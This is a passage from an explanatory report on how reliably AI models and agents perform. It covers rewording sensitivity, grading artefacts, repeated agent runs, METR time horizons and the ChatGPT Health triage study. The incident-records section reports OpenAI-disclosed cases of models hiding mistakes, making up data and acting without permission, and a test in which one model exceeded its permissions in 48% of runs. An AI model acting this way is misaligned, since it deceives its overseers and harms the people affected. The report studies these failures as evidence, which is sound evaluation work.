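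In 11 of the 12, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness on 6.6% of repeated attempts and on 17.2% of attempts with different wordings. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of questions right, so few correct answers could become wrong.

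Asking a question five times in the same words therefore makes a model look more consistent than it is. When the researchers used five different wordings instead, Reliable@5 fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points and Access@5 rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

Even when the researchers switched off the models' random choice of words, repeating an identical question changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2–4.9% of cases, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. BenchDrift tested each wording only once on each model, so some of the answers it counts as made wrong by rewording may have changed for this reason instead. That would help to explain why even blank space seemed to make more than a tenth of correct answers wrong.

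### Changes of meaning

Language models did all the checks on meaning in BenchDrift, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared these checks with human judgment. This matters for the problem about the four books. The original states that the third book is 5 mm thinner than the second, but the rewording that Phi-4 failed asks how much thinner it is. If the full reworded problem no longer gives this fact, Phi-4 was right to say that it lacked information. This type of rewording, which splits a problem into questions, also broke the most answers. Other types include removing content and adding ambiguity, and neither seems likely to preserve a question's meaning reliably.

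Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms in one version of a test and rearrange sentences in another. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by 1.6. The paper concludes that models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure. But in one example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original option is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew it might hesitate over the new version too.

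Lost technical terms could also explain why larger models lost more points on MMLU than smaller ones, since removing terms doesn't hurt a model that could not use them. The 1.6 points are probably a better estimate of the effect of wording alone, because rearranging a sentence keeps its terms. The ranking on MMLU barely changed under either kind of rewording (Kendall's tau was 0.98 and 0.99).

*Same Question, Different Answers* shows how much a stricter check of paraphrases can matter. A single language model did the original check, and people agreed with it on 92.4% of pairs of GSM8K questions. Agreement rose to about 97.7% when GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. With the stricter check, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from its most common one fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1%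 for the weaker Llama-3 8B. Faulty paraphrases thus seem to account for a good part of the instability in strong models but very little in weak ones.

The October study used the stricter kind of check, and people agreed with it on 97–98% of 1,072 pairs. Even a few errors can matter when a model has to succeed on every formulation. If 2.3% of the GSM8K formulations changed the meaning, about 15% of questions with seven rewordings would contain at least one faulty version. For a typical model, the wording changed the result on 20% of GSM8K questions. Many small shifts in meaning would not change the answer to a maths problem, so faulty versions probably explain only part of this 20%, but nobody has measured how much.

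### Is the marking to blame?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid marking caused much of the sensitivity earlier researchers had found. For instance, a rule that compares words gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the answer key has "50 years". Another common method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. A different prompt can change the score from either method even if the model would have written an equally good answer.

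The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. With the probability method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When another language model marked the answers, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. This change also raised the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the objection on a smaller scale. Its scoring method also includes paraphrases of each answer option, which narrowed the gaps between test versions by 1.5–2.5 points on similar science questions.

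This is strong evidence that many of the large swings in average scores were artefacts, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect on individual answers. The templates mostly changed the instructions and the labels of the options, not the question itself. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The mark was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% of those in GPQA-Diamond. These figures don't imply great instability, because a model that answers a question 12 times has many chances to make a mistake. They are what one would expect if average scores were steady while some individual answers varied.

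The 2026 studies answer the objection to different degrees. Faghih and colleagues marked mathematics with software that recognises equivalent expressions, and Hua and colleagues had found that rules of this kind gave rankings as stable as those from a language model. Rigid matching therefore can't easily explain why results changed with the wording on 20–24% of the questions in GSM8K and MATH-500. The larger shares on TruthfulQA (55%) and MMLU (37%) are less certain. The TruthfulQA figure depends on the judgment of language models, although *Same Question, Different Answers* guards against individual errors by requiring three of four judges to agree. The MMLU figure depends on software that extracts the chosen option from the model's reply.

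BenchDrift's marking was less well checked. Its marker accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer, which prevents the crudest errors, but nobody compared its marks with a person's. When a different model checked meaning and marked answers, the average share of problems that models lost through rewording fell from 45.9% to 36.2%. The paper describes such shifts as within the margin of error, but the margins are only about 4 points. The ranking of models from most to least fragile hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages.

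*perturber* (2026) reports that replacing words with easily confused ones had almost no net effect on accuracy, although about fifty answers changed on each model. This fits the pattern of steady averages and unsteady individual answers, but the study still ranked options by probability, so it is open to Hua and colleagues' objection.

### Medical questions

The most relevant paper for a hospital is *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), which warns that small changes of phrasing can make medical models give harmful advice. The evidence is thin. The study tested five old models, including GPT-3.5, on 100 medical exam questions. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99% to 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to 94% when the sentence structure changed. The paper's conclusion calls these figures accuracy, but a valid response is not necessarily correct.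 The study also wrongly used "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body.

The study does illustrate a kind of failure that the others would miss. In one example, a model still diagnosed chronic lung disease correctly after a change of vocabulary, but renamed the fields of the structured output it had been told to produce. A nurse reading the reply would hardly notice, but hospital software looking for a field called "answer" would not find it.

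Kostić and colleagues provide better evidence about clinical advice. They used 20 cases written by physicians, with 135 open-ended questions, and scored the answers to each case out of 50 for how well they followed medical guidelines. Substituting synonyms lowered the 23 models' scores by an average of 1.25 points, and rearranging sentences lowered them by 0.54. GPT-5-mini, one of the best models, scored 39.6 on the original wording and lost 2.1 points with synonyms and 1.6 with rearrangement. These losses are small, but each is an average, so a model could have given better advice on some reworded cases and much worse advice on others. The models' ranking also changed more than on MMLU, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 for synonyms and 0.87 for rearrangement.

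### The strongest current models

None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence, from models one or two generations older, is mixed.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses puzzles about who is in front of or behind whom. Changing the order of the statements altered the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points, but completely rewriting the statements lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. Adding irrelevant statements barely changed GPT-5-mini's overall score, because 14.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

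Typing errors, a different test from rewording, also affect recent models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. Each result came from only 100 questions, so the exact order of the systems is uncertain. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) found that paraphrasing questions about geographic data changed the ranking, putting GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of a specialised search system. Claude wrote the paraphrases, which may have helped it.

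The October study gives some reason to expect today's best models to be more consistent. Moving to a larger model in the same family raised the average reliable share on all five benchmarks where the researchers examined this, for example from 68% to 81% on GSM8K. But GPT-5's losses on the logic puzzles show that a capable model can still depend on wording, and there are no comparable figures for its successors.

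A hospital can measure this itself at little cost. Testing two formulations of half the questions takes no more model calls than testing one formulation of all of them. Faghih and colleagues found that this was enough to estimate mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points on the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions. Fifty emergency questions would be far too few for such precision. The study gave equal weight to paraphrases written by a language model. These may leave out details that callers would mention, such as having ibuprofen in the cupboard, so the formulations should come from real callers where possible.

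## Repeated runs and incident records of AI agents

So far, the night line's assistant has only answered questions. Suppose the hospital also lets it look up a caller's record, book appointments and send repeat prescriptions to a pharmacy. It is then an agent, a language model that pursues a goal by using tools and choosing each action based on the result of the last. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads them.

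Chance also affects long tasks more. If a task takes 20 steps and an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes the task only 82% of the time. The same agent may therefore fail a task that it completed on an earlier run.

Agent benchmarks typically run each task once, so a score of 60% can't show whether an agent always completes the same 60% of its tasks or has a 60% chance of completing each one. Telling the two apart requires running the tasks again.

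### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customers' requests for refunds, cancellations or booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

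The study measured four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times without changing it | How similar the outcomes, actions and costs were |
| Robustness | Wrote five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats | Accuracy under each change, divided by normal accuracy |
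| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Calibration and discrimination |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission | How often agents broke rules, and how serious it was |

For outcome consistency, let $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$ be the shares of runs in which the agent solves each of $T$ tasks. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1, and the measure is the average of these scores:

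$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{(2s_1-1)^2+(2s_2-1)^2+\dots+(2s_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

A task scores $(2\times 1-1)^2=1$ if the agent solves it in all five runs, and $(2\times 0.6-1)^2=0.04$ if the agent solves it in three of the five. Two agents with 60% accuracy could therefore score 1 and 0.04, if the first always solves the same 60% of tasks and the second solves every task three times out of five.

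A task that the agent fails in all five runs also scores 1, because the formula measures only whether the outcome repeats. With a single run per task, every agent would get a perfect score. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 over five runs but 0.33 over three.

Over the two years of releases, agents became better calibrated and broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. But outcome consistency remained low across all the models. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

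The agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Most handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Many were still sensitive to rewording, although the newest models were generally somewhat better. Results also depended on the kind of work. According to *Key Findings*, the Princeton University team's summary of the study, an agent that is reliable at open-ended tasks may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa.

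Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that weak models fail the same hard tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

The comparison between old and new models may also understate any improvement in consistency. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults. With only 26 airline tasks, the margin of error on an agent's accuracy is also large, at up to 19 points either way. Errors in the benchmark are a less likely explanation for the low consistency, because removing the 24 faulty tasks did not reliably raise it. Removing them did improve calibration, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key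 is wrong.

### An average of reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues also average their scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, with equal weight, into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate requirement, so good scores elsewhere can't make up for unsafe behavior.

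The same reasoning counts against averaging the other three. Consistency is an average of three parts (outcomes, actions and costs), so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. If it fell from 1 to 0.1, the agent's overall score would drop by only 0.10, and the agent could make up the loss by varying its costs and the order of its actions less. If callers with identical requests got different decisions, a hospital would hardly accept that exchange.

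The overall score also affects the study's best-known finding, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Two of the three robustness tests, which make up two-ninths of the score, have little room for improvement because most models already do well on them. The low outcome consistency figures are better evidence because they don't depend on the averaged score.

Even the separate safety score averages over severity. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average harm, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity, and subtracts the result from 1. One high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, and so do four low-severity ones. The τ-bench results also include a breakdown of violations by severity, which avoids this problem.

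The overall score therefore has the same fault that the researchers criticise. The harm is limited because they also publish the individual measures and advise users to examine those that matter for their application.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs separate tests as models improve, because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. They accept that an agent that always succeeds would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of success every time. But they say that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

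The strength of the objection depends on the task. If an agent's average accuracy is $a$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, so the measure is not fully independent of accuracy, although the study describes it as independent. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If these are success rates, outcome consistency must be at least 0.92 on the mathematics problems but could be as low as 0.20 on OSWorld 2.0. The objection is therefore nearly right about the mathematics problems but premature for the kind of computer work the night line's agent would do.

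### Three runs of an exam task

Some agents fail by delivering nothing. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a clerical task from medical education. Each model received a 60-question endocrinology exam and had to list eight details about every question, such as its type, chapter and difficulty, rather than answer it. The researchers ran the task three times on each model through its ordinary website. A question counted as a success only if all eight details were right, and a run without output scored zero.

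| Model | Success in completed runs | Average over all three runs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | None |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.7% | Refused to read the file once |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 66.7% | Platform cut it off once |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 33.3% | Declined the task twice |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.6% | 25.6% | Shortened or rewrote entries |

GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were perfect whenever they finished, but each failed at least one run completely. The paper argues that a single-run test would have ranked them among the best. That result would have depended on luck. If one of each model's three runs had been picked at random, all three models would have looked perfect only 15% of the time. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem, since it completed every run but did the work badly.

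Three runs can show that a model is unreliable, but they are too few to show that it is reliable. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 63% of the time, it would have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Some failures came from the websites rather than the models, so a hospital that connected the same models to its own software might avoid those failures but have others.

For one question, four models replaced the level of understanding that the examiner had assigned with a level of their own. This error was harder to notice than a missing table, because a teacher who only checked that the table was complete would have missed it.

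### How long a task an agent can complete

Results can also depend on task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

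A 50% success rate can come from different patterns of success and failure. The GPT-5 agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. For a task of length $t$, the analysts fit a curve with two parameters for each model, the 50% horizon $h$ and a slope $\beta$. From the curve they can calculate the horizon $t_p$ for any success rate $p$:

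$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},\qquad t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The bracket equals 1 when $p=0.5$, so the horizon is $h$, and 1/4 when $p=0.8$, which makes the horizon shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.57. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would have been 3 hours.

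If we put 99% into the formula for Opus 4.6, the horizon falls to about 14 seconds. That figure is unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve at its far end. METR does not publish 99% horizons, since they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort them. The hospital would still want to know the 99% horizon before it let an agent send prescriptions unchecked.

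The 50% horizon can fall even when an agent gets better, so comparing agents by that number alone can favor the worse one. METR recalculated the results for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

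These estimates are also very uncertain for strong models, because the tests contain few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling human completion times changed the estimated speed of progress by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The charts show the trend more reliably than they show which tasks an agent can do today.

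METR published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

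Software can check most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons, and agents do less well on tasks it can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The newest models are getting better at designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar".

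Agents' performance also varies across tasks within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on the company's own research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports some of the results, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, the writing of software that runs trained models.

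Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's charts greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam extrapolated horizons at 80% success from METR's data, and they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts those internal figures at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

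The comparison is better evidence of a large gap than of the exact ratios. Naam estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's combined scale, and METR did not measure them. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

### Incident records

Reports of what agents have done wrong are a separate kind of evidence. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026, all from training or evaluation. They included attempts to hide mistakes, made-up data and actions without permission. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company disclosed four more in October, which involved financial, medical and government data.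 It rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

These reports prove that such failures happen, but not how often. Ten cases would mean a failure rate of 1% if there were a thousand runs, but one in a million if there were ten million. The count also depends on how hard a company looks for failures and how much it chooses to publish. A developer that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as its agents behave better, so a buyer can't rank companies by the number of cases they publish.

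Benchmarks have a known number of runs but can easily miss rare failures. Five runs of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. Even if all 130 were independent and none had a serious violation, the true rate of serious violations could still be as high as 2.3%. Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent, and if the five runs of each task count as a single trial, the upper limit is about 11%. A company whose agents did something severe once in 10,000 runs would see about 100 cases in a million runs, but a benchmark of this size would probably show none. A simulated airline also has no real websites where an agent could do damage.

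A tester can turn an incident into a benchmark by recreating the conditions that led to it. OpenAI did this after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is good evidence of improvement under those conditions. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use, where most tasks are possible and the safeguards are on. A test based on one incident may also miss other kinds of unauthorised action.

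The hospital could collect both kinds of evidence by logging every run of its agent. If staff found two wrong prescriptions in 8,000 runs, the observed rate would be one in 4,000. To trust that figure, they would also have to check a random sample of the apparently successful runs, because a wrong prescription that nobody noticed would look like a success in the log.

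## Tests graded by how much an error would harm

Two wrong prescriptions in 8,000 runs could be two duplicate orders that a pharmacist discards, or two overdoses. To tell these apart, a tester has to grade errors by severity. One way is to decide before the test how urgent or dangerous each case is, then report the errors for each grade separately. Medical triage suits this method because its categories are already ranked by urgency and errors can go in two directions. Under-triage gives a patient less urgent care than she needs, while over-triage sends her to a doctor or hospital she doesn't need.

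The best-known test of this kind examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Its critics and defenders have both published their data, so outsiders can recalculate the main figures.

### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the product that began two days after its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results, making 60 vignettes (short case descriptions). The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious. This gave 16 variants of each vignette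 and 960 responses.

In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had set the right answers using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes were clear cases with one right level, and the other half were edge cases in which two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The results for the clear cases were as follows.

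| Right advice | Vignettes | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |
| **All** | **30** | **480** | **66%** |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle and worst at both ends. With the other rows unchanged, the total would have been 60% if every emergency answer had been wrong and 73% if every one had been right.

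The errors at the two ends also differ in severity. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases, but mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment, and it sent none of these patients to an emergency department. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) wrongly reported that the product told 64.8% of "safe individuals" to seek immediate care.

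Adding test results to the message raised accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the benefit went to people who weren't very ill. Over-triage of non-urgent cases fell from 95.3% to 34.4%, while under-triage of emergencies rose slightly, from 15 of 32 responses to 18. That increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the 23-point average gain extended to emergencies.

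In the edge cases, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its advice on the baseline version in 3.3% of responses without a remark from a friend or relative and in 13.3% of responses with one. The paper gives an odds ratio of 11.7, which readers could mistake for a twelvefold increase, but the share of changed answers rose fourfold. The abstract attributes the effect to people who play symptoms down and says most changes were toward less urgent care. However, some remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. The study therefore shows that other people's opinions can influence the advice, but it is weak evidence that they make the advice less safe.

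ChatGPT also has a "Help is available" banner that links to a US crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results. The researchers then expanded the set to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared at least once for four of them and never for the other ten.

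Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted because the banner appeared for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind, which leaves three of the other eight. If the four banners had been spread at random across the 14 vignettes, there would be a 41% chance that at most one fell among those six. According to the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers also told the journal's referees that they had found no systematic relationship with severity. The evidence that the banner favoured less dangerous cases is therefore weak, but there is strong evidence that it was inconsistent, which alone is a serious fault in a safeguard.

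The confidence ChatGPT Health stated for each answer did not help find the errors. It averaged 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a right answer.

### The four vignettes behind the 52%

The study became famous for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from four vignettes about two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, gives the figure as "more than half" without mentioning how few different emergencies it covers.

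| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| **All** | **33 of 64 (51.6%)** |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The under-triage rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, so the combined rate of 52% is far from both. In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health often identified a warning sign, such as slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

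One referee objected that four vignettes were very few for the study's main claim. The same referee later added that if the variations hardly changed the product's answers, the researchers had not really tested it 960 times. Trials are dependent in this way when test-makers write one emergency in several wordings. If the 64 responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. But they cover only two conditions, so whatever the margin, they can't show much about emergencies in general.

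In reply to the referee, the researchers pointed to a further test of four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 responses gives 33 errors in 192, or 17%.

The 17% is no better an estimate than the 52%. The researchers chose the extra cases because they were classic presentations, and ran them more than two weeks after the main test, when OpenAI may already have changed the model. Both figures are averages weighted by the researchers' choice of emergencies, and nobody has measured the mix of real ones. If attacks like those in the asthma vignettes made up 5% of real emergencies, and the product handled all the others as well as it handled strokes, it would under-triage about 4% of emergencies. If such attacks made up half, it would under-triage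 44%.

A narrower finding holds despite these objections. The version of ChatGPT Health that OpenAI offered in early January 2026 repeatedly gave less urgent advice for a worsening asthma attack than three physicians thought right. A hospital could use this finding to send callers with asthma straight to a nurse, but it could not have used the 52% figure to decide which callers to send.

### Letters and free text

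*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a reply from Macquarie University, examined how much the results depended on the format of the questions. The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter, even if it would normally have asked the patient something first.

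In the first of the reply's two studies, five models answered 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free-text answers. The gap was much larger in an asthma scenario that the researchers ran 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 6 times. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

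This suggested that the exam format had caused the failures, but the second study complicated that explanation. It tested six models on the baseline versions of the 60 original vignettes. A language model rewrote the vignettes as patients might tell them, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Format | Accuracy on all vignettes | Under-triage of the four emergencies |
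|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now did slightly worse than the original prompt, and a forced letter did best when the message was in a patient's words. So Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped their paper's earlier general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points across the formats, but the emergency rate tripled between the first row and the third.

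Much of the difficulty comes from sorting prose answers into four categories. A model might tell a patient with possible ketoacidosis to check her blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings are high or she can't take them. That advice is more urgent than C, which allows up to 48 hours, but not quite D. Two language models marked the free-text answers by their main recommendation and gave such advice a C. Every free-text answer that under-triaged one of the four emergencies gave same-day advice of this kind. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report.

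The marking was also uncertain. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes. A physician labelled a sample of 23 answers that deliberately included many hard cases, and agreed with both judges on only 4, but rated 20 as safe. Most of the remaining disagreement was about what the patient should do, not about what the model had recommended.

The reply's limits matter as much as the original study's. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Each format also produced a new response, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges marked it. Like the 52%, the 17% comes from four vignettes, and all eight of its errors were on the symptoms-only asthma case.

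Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their rates with ChatGPT Health's results on the baseline versions, where it missed one of four emergencies. This comparison is too favorable to ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma case in 15 of its 16 variants. The baseline happens to be the one variant it got right.

The symptoms-only asthma vignette is the most informative case in the dispute, because the six models also under-triaged it more than half the time in every format. Either many models share a weakness or the answer marked correct is too strict. The physician who checked the Macquarie results didn't think asthma had to be a D, but the three physicians in the original study did. The headline depends heavily on that judgment, because accepting a C for asthma would remove 28 of the 33 original errors and leave an emergency rate of 16%, based on ketoacidosis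 alone.

### Whether a conversation would help

OpenAI also objected to the study's format. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that it did not reflect how people usually discuss health with ChatGPT and gave a misleading picture of ChatGPT's performance. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on one message.

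Ramaswamy and colleagues had expected the opposite, that the product would do worse with real patients because patients leave things out. Their vignettes were complete and well organised, so they thought the product was unlikely to do better with messier messages. Neither side has tested its prediction on ChatGPT Health. The disagreement is about whether the system would ask the question that reveals the emergency.

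*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this skill in 11 other models. It reveals a patient's story in stages and checks after each one whether the model responds correctly, which may mean asking for more information. Even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do, the models asked in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have. They usually recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. Follow-up questions can correct bad advice only if the model asks them, so OpenAI's objection would be stronger with evidence that its product does.

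Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the patient's answers are written in advance, so that a model can ask questions before anyone grades its advice. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

*CARE-Bench* also includes real models that resemble the invented assistants A and B. These are some of its results with the short instruction:

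| Model | Accuracy | Urgent cases missed | Other cases called urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.9% | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.1% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.1% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 46.1% | 37.3% | 6.0% |

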